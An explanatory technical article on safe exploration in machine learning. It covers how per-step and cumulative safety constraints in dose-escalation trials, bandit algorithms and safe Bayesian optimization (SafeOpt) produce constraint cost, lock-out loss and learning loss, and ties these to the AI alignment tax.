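# How safety constraints shrink the set of outcomes a learning system can ever reach

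## What a learner gives up when every step must be shown to be safe

Safe exploration is the area of machine learning that studies systems that learn by trial and error and must respect a safety limit while they learn. The limit may protect patients in a drug trial, a robot and the people around it, or a company's daily income. To respect it, the learner has to pass over options that might have turned out well. Some of this loss fades as evidence builds up, but some can last as long as the limit does, and the two are easy to confuse.

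In the first human trial of a new cancer drug, for example, doctors look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, which nobody knows beforehand. They start with a dose they consider safe from animal data or experience with other diseases and work upwards, as *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* describes. Most use the "3 + 3" rule. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next three receive the next dose up. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose. If two or more patients have severe side effects at the same dose, that dose is too high and escalation stops.

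In a phase I cancer trial that raises doses step by step, doctors can't try a higher dose until the current one has been found safe enough. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, reviewed 256 trials and found that about half of those that raised doses this way never reached the maximum tolerated dose. A trial can also end because it has run through its planned doses, so this figure doesn't measure lost benefit, but it does show that a cautious search often ends without identifying the highest dose patients can tolerate.

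The 3 + 3 rule is also much looser than a requirement to prove safety. If a dose causes severe reactions in 30% of patients, a common upper limit in such trials, there is still about a 34% chance that three patients in a row will have none (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). To rule out a rate of 30% or more with 95% confidence, doctors would need nine patients in a row without a severe reaction.

### Bandits, regret and confidence

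Computer scientists study repeated choices of this kind as bandit problems, which are named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and were originally applied to medical trials. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which a learner faces a fixed list of options, called arms, over many rounds. Each arm has an average reward that the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward, so it has to use some rounds to try arms that may be poor.

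Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always playing a stated best option. Some regret is unavoidable, so theorists study how fast it grows. If it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the learner loses about 100 units over 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 over a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and continues to shrink. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average loss per round stays constant.

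A confidence bound is one end of a range that very probably contains an option's true average. The range narrows roughly with the square root of the number of times the learner tries the option. The failure probability, δ, is the chance that the guarantee breaks, and it usually covers the whole run. For instance, *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) builds its ranges so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's range contains its true average in every round. Covering everything at once means that the learner needs more data to prove an option safe. If a trial tests five doses and allows a 5% chance of error overall, each dose can have 1%, and each then needs thirteen clean patients instead of nine.

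A learner can use such bounds to judge safety in two ways. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) lets the learner try any arm whose risk might still be acceptable and drop it once the evidence rules that out. This learner does play unsafe arms, but the number of such plays grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The stricter approach permits an arm only if its risk stays under the limit even at the upper end of its estimated range. These arms form the certified safe set. Only this approach meets the requirement that each step be shown safe before the learner takes it.

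### Three demands that go by the same name

"Safe learning" can mean at least three things. The weakest requirement is that the final policy, the rule of behaviour the system ends up with, must be safe. This doesn't limit how the system learns, so a car controller can crash ten thousand times in a simulator during training and still meet it.

A cumulative constraint is stronger, provided that the total includes the learning period. It caps a running total, so good results leave room for later risks. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its web page, but whose total income must never fall more than 10% below what the current page would have earned. Each round with the current page adds a tenth of that page's usual income to the amount the company can risk. Trying a worthless page uses up nine tenths of a round's usual income. Nine ordinary rounds therefore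 offset one complete failure, and the company can go on to test every version on its list.

A learner that must be safe at every step cannot save up in this way. In safe exploration, all the intermediate policies have to be safe, as well as the final one. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, treat this as the essential difference from safe reinforcement learning in general. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), this is much harder to guarantee than a safe end result.

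An example from Chen and colleagues shows how limiting cumulative harm affects patients differently from limiting harm at every step. Treatment 1 has an average benefit of ½ and does no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 1 and always harms. If average harm over 1,000 patients must not exceed 10%, the best plan gives treatment 2 to 100 people and treatment 1 to the other 900, for a total benefit of 550. Under an every-step constraint, all 1,000 receive treatment 1, for a total benefit of 500. The cumulative limit therefore produces 50 more units of benefit but allows 100 people to be harmed.

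Even a rule that applies to each round can act as a budget that allows some harm, if it limits only expected harm. If a lottery gives every patient a 10% chance of treatment 2, the expected harm in each round meets the limit, but about 100 people still come to harm. The same gap between expected and actual harm exists in reinforcement learning, where an action changes the situation in which the system makes its next choice. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions.

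*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that every policy the system runs during learning keeps its expected total cost under the limit. Because the limit applies to expected cost, any single run can still exceed it, however small δ is. Anyone reading a safety theorem has to check what the limit applies to before asking how likely the guarantee is to hold.

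### Where the loss comes from

Take a learner that plays for T rounds. Let B be the average reward of the best option overall, S that of the best safe option, and R that of the best option in the reachable safe set, which is everything that the certified safe set can ever grow to include from a given start. Then:

**total loss = constraint cost + lock-out loss + learning loss**

**T·B − reward earned = T·(B − S) + T·(S − R) + (T·R − reward earned)**

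The second line holds for any learner because S and R cancel, so it proves nothing by itself. The literature mostly leaves this decomposition implicit, but it helps organize the results because its three parts have different causes. The constraint cost comes from the rule itself, so even a learner that knew everything would incur it. Lock-out loss comes from what the rule prevents the learner from ever finding out, and learning loss from what the learner is still finding out. The first two grow in proportion to T whenever they are above zero, while the third can grow more slowly and become negligible per round.

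Suppose four doses of a drug help 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of patients. The fourth is too toxic. The third is tolerable, but it is so far above the second that no result at the second dose can show that it is safe. A trial of 1,000 patients gives 30 the first dose and 970 the second, and helps 394 people. Giving everyone the fourth dose would have helped 900. Of the 506 missing successes, 300 come from ruling out the fourth dose (constraint cost), 200 from being unable to show that the third is safe (lock-out loss), and 6 from giving 30 patients the first dose instead of the second (learning loss).

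This trial's regret is 6 when measured against the second dose, 206 against the third, and 506 against the fourth. All three figures are correct, and papers on safe learning differ in the baseline they measure regret against.

Wu and colleagues compare their learner with the best arm overall. Chen and colleagues compare theirs with the best safe arm and add a penalty for every unsafe choice. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, also use the best safe action, but require the learner to stay within the limit in every round. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tune the controller of a flying robot and compare their result with the best setting that a safe search could reach from its starting point. They explain that, in general, no method can find the true optimum without risking a violation.

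| Work | Standard of comparison | Losses left out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | best option overall | none |
| Chen and colleagues | best safe option | constraint cost |
| Sridharan and Yoo | best safe option | constraint cost |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | best option in the reachable safe set | constraint cost and lock-out loss |

The lock-out loss can still be very large when the result in the last row is zero. Slow-growing regret against the best safe option is a much stronger finding because it implies that there is no lock-out loss, but it also needs stronger assumptions.

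The learning loss can be negative, because under a cumulative constraint the learner may sometimes choose an unsafe option that has a higher reward than any safe one, as with the 100 patients on treatment 2.

### Why the learner must know something beforehand

A learner that starts with no prior knowledge cannot show that every step is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) explains this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited harm, and the learner has no information about which is which. It can only find out by trying one, so no algorithm can do better than a guess.

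Every method relies on some outside knowledge. The simplest kind is a safe seed set, which contains options known to be safe before learning starts, like the first dose in a drug trial. Sridharan and Yoo state that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner is given such a set. The seed is often a single baseline, such as the treatment already in use. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) requires the expected result at every stage to be no more than a fixed amount below the baseline's.

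How much a learner can explore also depends on the slack, the margin by which the known option meets the safety limit. Suppose the limit is a 30% risk of harm and the known dose carries a 10% risk, so the slack is 20 percentage points. An untested drug might, at worst, harm everyone who takes it. If a lottery picks the untested drug with probability p and the known dose otherwise, its average risk in that worst case is 10% + 90% × p, which stays within the limit as long as p is at most 2/9. With no slack, p must be zero and the learner can't try anything untested. Liaw and Plaut observe that bounds on loss in this type of work usually vary inversely with the slack. The lottery is allowed only when the limit applies to its average risk rather than to each actual dose.

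For that stricter limit, the learner needs a reason to believe that an untried option is safe. The reason is usually an assumption of smoothness, meaning that similar options have similar effects. The Lipschitz constant quantifies this as an upper bound on how fast a function can change between nearby inputs. If 50 mg of a drug carries a risk of at most 10%, and each further milligram adds at most one percentage point, then every dose up to 70 mg stays within a 30% limit. Yang and colleagues prove that some link of this kind is necessary, because a safe region that is already as large as current knowledge allows cannot grow unless data from inside it give information about what lies outside.

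The learner has to assume the constant in part, because a steep drop may lie among the doses it isn't allowed to try. A value that is too low voids the guarantee, while one that is too high keeps the guarantee but reduces the range of doses that can be shown to be safe. At two points per milligram, the same evidence is enough to approve doses only up to 60 mg. If 65 mg is in fact the best safe dose and no further evidence can show that it is safe, the difference in outcome between the two doses is a lock-out loss caused entirely by the assumed constant.

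### The connection to the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that developers give up to make an AI system aligned. Writers differ on what it includes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) counts technical, financial and procedural burdens, and says the total could be negative, an "alignment subsidy", if the same methods also improve performance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build general AI, describes the tax as the extra computation and time that slow development.

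A tax that only slows development behaves like a learning loss. The careful developer reaches the same place later, and a rival's lead equals the delay. With lock-out loss and constraint cost, some systems stay out of reach however long the developer works, and a rival who ignores the safety requirement keeps the advantage for as long as the requirement stands. A developer deciding whether to accept the tax most needs to know how much of the loss extra time can recover, and an estimate that gives only a total leaves this out.

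## Bandit theory: how much reward is lost while learning safely

For bandit problems, theorists can calculate how much of the reward lost to safety constraints a learner can recover with more time. When the limit applies to a running total, the learner recovers nearly all of it. When the limit applies to every step, the loss can also be temporary, but this requires stronger assumptions about how the options are related and what the learner knows at the start.

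### Paying for trials out of a budget

Wu and colleagues, whose web-page company may lose at most 10% of its usual income, give the learner a default arm and K alternatives. Every arm has an average reward between 0 and 1, and μ0 stands for the default's. The learner may give up a fraction α of what the default would have earned, so after t rounds its total must be at least (1 − α)·μ0·t. Its budget is whatever it has earned above that minimum:

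**budget = total average reward of the arms played so far − (1 − α)·μ0·t**

The total uses the arms' true averages, so an unlucky streak on a good arm doesn't break the rule.

At α = 0.1, as in the web-page example, the learner needs nine default plays before one blind trial of an arm that might earn nothing. A stricter limit makes the wait much longer. If the default earns 0.5 per round and α = 0.01, each default play adds only 0.005 to the budget and a blind trial may use up 0.495, so the learner needs 99 default plays.

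In general, the learner needs (1 − α)/α default plays before it can first try an unknown arm. This number is finite for every α above zero, so a cumulative constraint delays the trial without preventing it. At α = 0, default plays build up no allowance for losses, so the learner can never try an arm it knows nothing about. A tiny α can have nearly the same effect if the run has a fixed end. At α = 0.0001, the first trial comes after 9,999 default plays, in the last round of a 10,000-round run.

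The paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In each round it computes a confidence range for every arm and, like UCB, picks the arm whose range reaches highest. It then calculates the smallest budget it could have left after playing that arm, assuming that every alternative is only as good as the bottom of its range. It plays the arm if that budget is zero or more, and the default otherwise. It repeats the calculation every round with its latest ranges, so once an arm turns out well, its earlier trials count in its favour too.

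Much of the delay comes from uncertainty about the alternatives. In the paper's simulation, the default earns 0.5 on average, one alternative earns 0.6 and three earn 0.4. At α = 0.1, playing a 0.4 arm uses an average of only 0.05 of the budget, which a single default play restores. But the learner has no estimate of the arm's reward at first, so it must build up enough budget to cover a reward of zero. Rewards are also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1. With the tighter of the paper's two formulas for the ranges, and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, even the 0.6 arm needs about 50 trials before the bottom of its range rises above zero. Until then, each trial is budgeted as if it earned nothing, so 50 trials require 450 default plays.

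### What the budget costs in the long run

With high probability, the regret of Conservative UCB over T rounds, measured against the best arm overall, is at most of the order of

**√(T·K·L) + K·L/(α·μ0)**

where L is a factor from the confidence ranges that grows no faster than the logarithm of T. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the price of the constraint, and apart from L it doesn't grow with T.

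The second term comes from counting default plays. An arm's gap is the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best arm's. The learner can rule out an arm with gap g after at most about 4L/g² trials, which use up at most about 6L/g of the budget. Each default play restores α·μ0, so the learner needs about 6L/(g·α·μ0) default plays, each of which loses the default's own gap, g0. The arm therefore adds about 6L/(α·μ0) × g0/g to the regret. A more careful count replaces g with the larger of g and g0 − g, so the last ratio is never above 2, and summing over K arms gives the second term. If the default is close to the best arm, g0 is small and even a strict limit may add little regret.

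A cruder plan is to play the default until the budget covers the most that ordinary UCB could lose, and only then start learning. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret by about 1/(α·μ0), which is 20 when α = 0.1 and μ0 = 0.5. Conservative UCB mixes learning with building up the budget, which adds a one-time amount to the regret instead of multiplying it.

No algorithm can entirely avoid the extra regret caused by the safety constraint. For any learner that keeps its expected total above the minimum, there is a problem on which its expected regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5·α·μ0) and √(K·T)/7.2. This matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and μ0 = 0.5, the second term, which doesn't depend on the constraint, is larger until α falls below about 0.6%. The lower bound holds even if the learner has to meet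 the minimum only at the end of the run. In the worst case, then, a company that must meet its minimum income every day loses no more, in order of magnitude, than one that must meet it only at the end.

The constants in the upper bound are loose. For the simulated arms at α = 0.1, the part of the bound due to the constraint is more than 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, although a learner that always played the default would lose only 1,000. The theorem therefore shows how the loss grows but little about its size. In the simulation, which averages about 4,000 runs per setting, Conservative UCB did worse relative to ordinary UCB as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1 and longer runs, its average loss per round came close to that of ordinary UCB. Knowing μ0 in advance made little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the minimum only in the last round, had low regret but violated the constraint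 in early rounds.

All of this regret is learning loss, and the constraint cost and lock-out loss are both zero. The best arm earns at least as much as the default, so the rule always permits it, and the budget always allows enough trials to find it.

The result changes if the learner may lose only a fixed total amount compared with the default, however long it plays. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) reports that when the default is a single fixed arm, this limit forces regret against other arms to grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. Wu and colleagues note that if the learner saw every arm's reward in every round, it could stay within the same limit with almost no extra regret.

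### Limits on every single step

When a constraint must hold at every step, safe rounds can't make up for a violation in another round. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) point out in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that a learner with a list of unrelated arms can't solve this problem, because playing the safe arm gives no information about the cost of the others. Sridharan and Yoo prove a more general impossibility result.

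Theorists therefore study linear bandits, in which the options are related. An option is a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs in a mixture, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The learner doesn't know the weights, but they are the same for every option, so trying one mixture gives information about others. Risk is also a weighted sum. Regret here means the reward lost compared with choosing the best safe option, so it excludes the difference in reward between that option and the best option overall.

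*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) proposed Safe-LUCB, one of the first algorithms for this setting. In the first of its two phases, the learner picks options at random from a small region that is safe for any weights within a known size bound. In the second, it keeps a set of weights that fit the data and considers only options that meet the limit under all of them. These options form its certified safe set, and it plays the one with the highest plausible reward.

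How fast regret grows depends on where the best safe option lies. If its risk is below the limit by some margin, the learner only has to reduce its uncertainty about risk to less than that margin. The first phase can then be short, growing only logarithmically with T. After that phase, the certified safe set contains the best safe option, and regret grows like √T, as it would without a limit.

If the best safe option lies exactly on the safety limit, no amount of data can certify it, because some uncertainty always remains. The certified safe set stops short of the limit by a distance that shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the length of the first phase. Leaving out constants, over T rounds the learner loses m in the first phase and T/√m afterwards. For a million rounds, the total loss is about 32,600 with a first phase of 1,000 rounds, 20,000 with 10,000 rounds, and about 103,000 with 100,000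 rounds. The best choice of m is of order T^(2/3), and so is the regret. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The second case is more important. Suppose that every mixture of two options is also an option, and that some forbidden option is better than the best safe one. If the best safe option were inside the limit, a small step towards the forbidden option would raise the reward and still be safe, which is a contradiction. So in these problems, whenever the limit lowers the best achievable reward, the best safe option lies exactly on the limit and only the weaker guarantee applies.

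Safe-LUCB gets the √T rate only if it is also given the gap between the best safe option and the safety limit, or a lower bound on that gap. Amani and colleagues suggest estimating the gap during learning, which worked well in their simulations but has no separate proof. They left open whether any algorithm could beat T^(2/3) when the gap is zero.

### How later algorithms got back to √T

The easiest case is a limit on reward, such as the floor that *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* sets below the baseline's reward. The best option earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always satisfies the limit. The algorithm explores by mixing the safest option it knows with a random one, in proportions that keep the mixture's reward above the floor. It plays the option that looks best only when the low end of that option's estimated reward range is above the floor, and its regret grows like √T·log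 T.

Pacchiano and colleagues keep lost reward to order √T even when the best safe option lies on the safety limit. They assume that the learner sees a noisy measurement of cost as well as reward, and that it can choose options partway between the known safe option and any other. Safe-LUCB has to infer risk from reward alone, so their result doesn't carry over to its setting in general.

If there is slack, the learner can always move part of the way toward the best safe option. Let s be the slack and u the learner's uncertainty about the cost of the best safe option. The learner can then certify a mixture that gives at least a share s/(s + 2u) to the best safe option and the rest to the known safe option. With a slack of 0.2, this share is 50% when the uncertainty is 0.1 and rises to 91% once the uncertainty falls to 0.01.

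The reward that the learner misses by stopping short is thus roughly proportional to its uncertainty. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, uses this. Like other UCB methods, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain options, but it makes the bonus large enough to cover the missing reward as well. The learner then keeps returning to the directions in which uncertainty limits how far it can go, and each visit reduces that uncertainty, so it doesn't need Safe-LUCB's separate exploration phase. The total uncertainty over T rounds grows only like √T.

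The drawback is a larger bonus, which sometimes leads the learner to try options that turn out to be poor. If r0 is the reward of the known safe option, 1 is the highest possible reward and s is the slack, the bonus has to be 1 + 2(1 − r0)/s times its usual size. For r0 = 0.5, this is 6 times at a slack of 0.2 and 21 times at 0.05. The regret bound grows by the same factor.

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) splits the problem into choosing a direction and finding out how far to go in it. Its algorithm picks the most promising direction as if the limit were as loose as the data allow, then scales the option down until it is certainly safe. If one direction is clearly better than all the others, a version of the algorithm that is given the size of the gap finds that direction in few rounds. After that, it only has to learn the distance to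 the limit. The part of the regret that grows like √T then no longer depends on the number of dimensions, d, which affects only a part that hardly grows with T.

### How much depends on slack

The known upper bounds below omit logarithmic factors and constants. Here, s is the slack of the known safe option, and g is how far its reward falls below that of the best safe option.

| Work | What must meet the limit | Regret grows like |
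|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues, best safe option inside the limit | each option played | √T |
| Amani and colleagues, best safe option on the limit | each option played | T^(2/3) |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | each option played | (1 + (1 − r0)/s)·d·√T |
| Gangrade and Saligrama | each option played | (1 + g/s)·√(d³·T) |
| Zuo and Stradi | expected cost of a lottery over options | √T/ρ + 1/(s·ρ) |

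Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, state the standard lower bound. Regret must grow at least like (d − 1)·√T in the worst case, even when the constraints never bind. The bound of Pacchiano and colleagues therefore already has the best possible dependence on T and d, but the best dependence on the slack is still unsettled. Their method can be slow to compute, because in each round the learner has to solve a problem that can be intractable. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, replace this problem with a linear program, which computers solve quickly, whenever linear inequalities describe the range of options. Their learner adds random noise to its estimates, picks the best option for the altered estimates, and scales it back towards the known safe option. Their regret bound is worse by a factor of √d, or about 3 in ten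 dimensions.

Gangrade and Saligrama also show that if the total size of all violations may grow like √T, their method needs no known safe option and the slack disappears from the regret bound. The factor 1/s thus comes from requiring no violations at all. Even under the looser rule, regret and total violation can't both grow more slowly than √T. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, give two algorithms for a related problem where each arm must earn a minimum revenue. One keeps regret close to logarithmic and lets violations grow like √T, and the other does the reverse.

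Pacchiano and colleagues prove that on some problems, a learner that allows no violations has regret of at least (1 − r0)/(21·s²), where s is the slack, provided the run is long enough. With r0 = 0.5, this is about 2 at a slack of 0.1 and about 240 at a slack of 0.01. Like the added regret in conservative bandits, it doesn't grow with T once the slack is fixed. But if the slack is as small as 1/√T, regret grows in proportion to T, and the learner gains nothing from learning within the run. Their upper bound multiplies √T by 1/s, while the lower bound only adds a fixed amount of regret, so the true effect of a small slack lies somewhere between the two.

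*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) closes this gap for a related problem. Rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the limit applies to the expected cost of a lottery over options, so a single draw can still exceed it. The paper distinguishes s, the slack of the option that the learner starts with, from ρ, the largest slack that any lottery could have. The learner first spends about 1/(s·ρ) rounds searching for a starting point with more slack, then learns from there. For s = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound on lost reward is about 1,000 for the search plus about 10,000 for the rest, compared with about 100,000 for a learner that kept its original starting point.

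Both terms are provably unavoidable. The larger one is unavoidable, for example, when an attractive option's cost could be either exactly at the limit or 0.001 above it. A million noisy rounds are barely enough to tell these cases apart. To be safe in both, the learner has to mix in an option with a slack of 0.1 about 1% of the time, so it spends about 10,000 of the million rounds on a worse option. It loses reward in those rounds even if the attractive option was safe all along.

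Zhang and colleagues separate the regret caused by noise from the regret caused by small slack in another way. They study a learner that can query its environment with a quantum computer, which makes it much faster to estimate averages. Its regret grows like a power of log T instead of √T. But a small slack still causes a slow start, which in the worst case adds regret proportional to 1/s, even if the learner knows exactly how much slack it has.

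### When the aim is to find the best option

In some problems, the goal is only to identify the best safe option at the end, and reward along the way doesn't matter. Safety constraints then increase the number of trials needed. Suppose a safety limit holds early trials of two drugs to a tenth of the full dose. If each drug's effect is proportional to its dose and the measurement noise is the same at every dose, the difference between the drugs is a tenth as large, so the learner needs a hundred times as many measurements to compare them as well as it could at full dose.

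*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2022) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of trials this problem requires when rewards and risks are linear. It also gives a safe algorithm for the case in which reward and risk are assumed only to rise with the dose. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Colin and colleagues, 2023) finds that a safety limit at every step adds a separate term to the number of trials, due to an initial phase of forced exploration much like the first phase of Safe-LUCB. In both cases the learner still finds the best safe option, but it takes longer.

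### Why the starting point has to reach in every direction

To guarantee safety at every step, a learner needs a safe starting point with some slack, a condition that *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) also states. Sometimes the problem supplies this starting point. In *Safety by Design* (2026), an action is an amount of something, and its cost falls to zero as the amount does. Doing nothing is therefore always safe, and the learner doesn't need a safe example from past experience.

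Besides a single safe point, the learner needs to be able to move away from that point in every direction that matters, so that it can measure each of the unknown weights. Amani and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the available options surround the zero option on all sides. Random choices from the small safe region then vary in all d dimensions. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that every point on the line from the safe option to any other option is available, so the learner can advance along it as it gathers evidence.

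Suppose a new drug adds at most 10 percentage points of risk per milligram and the limit on risk is 30%. A 3 mg dose is then safe whatever the true figure is. If trials at 3 mg show that the drug adds only about 1 point per milligram, the learner can work up to almost 30 mg. The learner can estimate the risk of large doses from small ones because it assumes that risk is proportional to dose. Gaussian-process methods, which assume only that risk changes smoothly, have to raise the dose in smaller steps.

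Now suppose the drug comes only in 20 mg tablets. One tablet carries a 20% risk of harm, which is well within the limit, but the learner cannot rule out that it would harm every patient who takes it. There is no smaller dose to test first, so the learner can never give the drug. If the drug is better than every treatment the learner can certify as safe, the learner keeps losing reward for as long as the limit applies.

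## Safe Bayesian optimization: how the permitted set grows and where it stops

An engineer tuning a robot's controller can't assume that risk is proportional to the setting. A slight increase may make the robot follow its path better, but a further slight increase may make it shake itself apart. Safe Bayesian optimization makes only the weaker assumption that risk changes smoothly with the setting, and it extends the permitted set step by step from a safe seed.

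### Predicting untried settings

Bayesian optimization searches for the best input to an unknown function when each trial takes a lot of time or money. The learner keeps a statistical model of the function, updates it after each trial and uses it to choose the next input. The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each input, it gives a best estimate of the function's value and a standard deviation that measures how uncertain the estimate is.

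The kernel is a formula for how closely the values at two settings are related. Under the common squared exponential kernel, the values at two settings a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three.

Suppose the model starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every setting, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner tries one setting and measures 2. The estimate there becomes 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.10. One length scale away, the estimate is 1.20, with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length scales away, the estimate is 0.02 and the standard deviation is still about 1, so the trial gives almost no information about that setting.

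The learner then forms a confidence range for each setting that extends β standard deviations above and below the estimate. A small β lets the learner explore quickly but makes the true value more likely to lie outside the range.

### How SafeOpt chooses each trial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. In its original form, SafeOpt requires the reward itself to stay above a threshold. If any option meets this limit, the best option overall does too, so the constraint cost is zero and any lasting loss is lock-out loss.

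Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to safety limits separate from the reward. They argue that robots need this because an aggressive controller can have a small average error and still overshoot dangerously. A setting x is safe if its safety margin, g(x), is zero or more.

The user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, a safe seed set and a Lipschitz constant L. In each round, the learner takes these steps:

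1. It updates the confidence range of every setting. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier ranges, so a range never widens.
2. It certifies a new setting if some certified setting has enough margin to cover the distance between them. To check this, it takes the low end of the certified setting's margin range and subtracts L times the distance. The result must be zero or more.
3. It lists the likely maximizers, which are the certified settings that could still turn out to have the highest reward.
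4. It lists the likely expanders. These are certified settings that would open up at least one new setting if their margin turned out to be at the top of its range.
5. It tries the setting with the widest range on either list.

The expanders matter because a setting with a poor reward may lead to a much better one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which always tries the certified setting with the highest plausible reward. They ran both for 100 rounds on 100 random functions, with 100 safe seeds for each function. SafeOpt had lower regret on average because Safe-UCB sometimes neglected low-reward settings at the edge of its safe set and got stuck.

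Regret was measured against the best setting in the reachable safe set. A third method, GP-UCB, which ignores the safety limit, had negative regret because it found settings better than any a safe learner could reach. The reward was also the safety measure in this experiment, so the safety limit did not rule out the best setting, and GP-UCB's advantage came from avoiding lock-out loss.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt and GP-UCB on two sets of recorded real-world data. The first contained film ratings, in which an "unsafe" recommendation was a film that the user had rated below the average of all ratings. The second came from rats with spinal cord injuries and measured how strongly their leg muscles responded to 126 patterns of electrical stimulation. GP-UCB soon made unsafe choices in both cases. SafeOpt explored much of the reachable safe set of stimulation patterns and very rarely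 recommended an unsafe film.

### The growth rule and what the theorem promises

Measurements are noisy, so a learner can know a margin only to some precision ε. Once it has measured its certified settings that precisely, it can extend the set by this rule:

**add x′ if some certified x has g(x) − ε − L·distance(x, x′) ≥ 0**

Each new setting may allow the rule to add others, and repeating the rule until it adds nothing more gives the reachable safe set. The true margins, the seed, L and ε determine this set before the first trial. The order in which the learner tries settings affects only how soon it reaches the full set.

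The SafeOpt theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and, after a limited number of trials, can identify a setting whose reward is within ε of the best in the reachable safe set. The proof tracks the ranges of the likely expanders, which keep narrowing while the certified safe set stays the same. Once all of these ranges are narrower than ε, either the next trial adds a new setting to the certified set or the learner has already certified every setting the rule allows.

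The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to (n + 1)/ε², where n is the number of settings the learner could reach with perfect measurements. Halving ε doubles the precision and takes about four times as many trials, ignoring slower-growing factors. The reward lost during these trials is learning loss.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find the best safe setting, because that setting may lie outside the reachable safe set. Sui and colleagues point out that no learner that relies on the Lipschitz constant and can measure only to precision ε can show that anything outside that set is safe, so this limit isn't a flaw in their algorithm.

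### An example with nine settings

Suppose a machine has nine settings with the following margins and rewards. The learner doesn't know these values and starts at setting 1.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin g | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The margin never changes by more than 1 between neighbouring settings, so L = 1 is correct. Let ε be 0.1. Setting 1 has a margin of 2, which leaves 1.9 after subtracting ε. That covers one step in either direction but not two, so the certified safe set grows to {0, 1, 2}. Setting 2 has a margin of 2.5, which leaves 2.4. That covers two steps, so the set grows to {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}.

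The permitted set stops growing at setting 4. Setting 3 has 1.4 left, enough to reach setting 4 but not setting 5. Setting 4 has only 0.5 left, which isn't enough for a single step. More precise measurements wouldn't help, because even with ε = 0 setting 4 would have only 0.6 left.

The best reward overall is 10, at the unsafe setting 5. The best safe reward is 8, at setting 8, and the best reachable reward is 4, at setting 4. In each round, the learner loses 2 to the safety constraint and another 4 to lock-out. SafeOpt would find setting 4, which satisfies its theorem, but would earn half the reward of the best safe setting.

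A second safe seed at setting 7 would remove the lock-out loss. Its margin of 1.4 leaves 1.3, which covers one step and opens settings 6 and 8. The learner could then earn a reward of 8, which it cannot do from setting 1 alone, however many trials it runs. In robotics, the GoSafe method is meant to reach separate safe regions without a second seed by keeping a backup controller ready to take over.

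### How cautious assumptions shrink the reachable set

If the user assumes L = 2 instead of 1, the learner never leaves setting 1, because a single step now requires a remaining margin of 2 and setting 1 has only 1.9. The best reachable reward falls from 4 to 1, even though the machine, the safety limit and the safe settings are the same.

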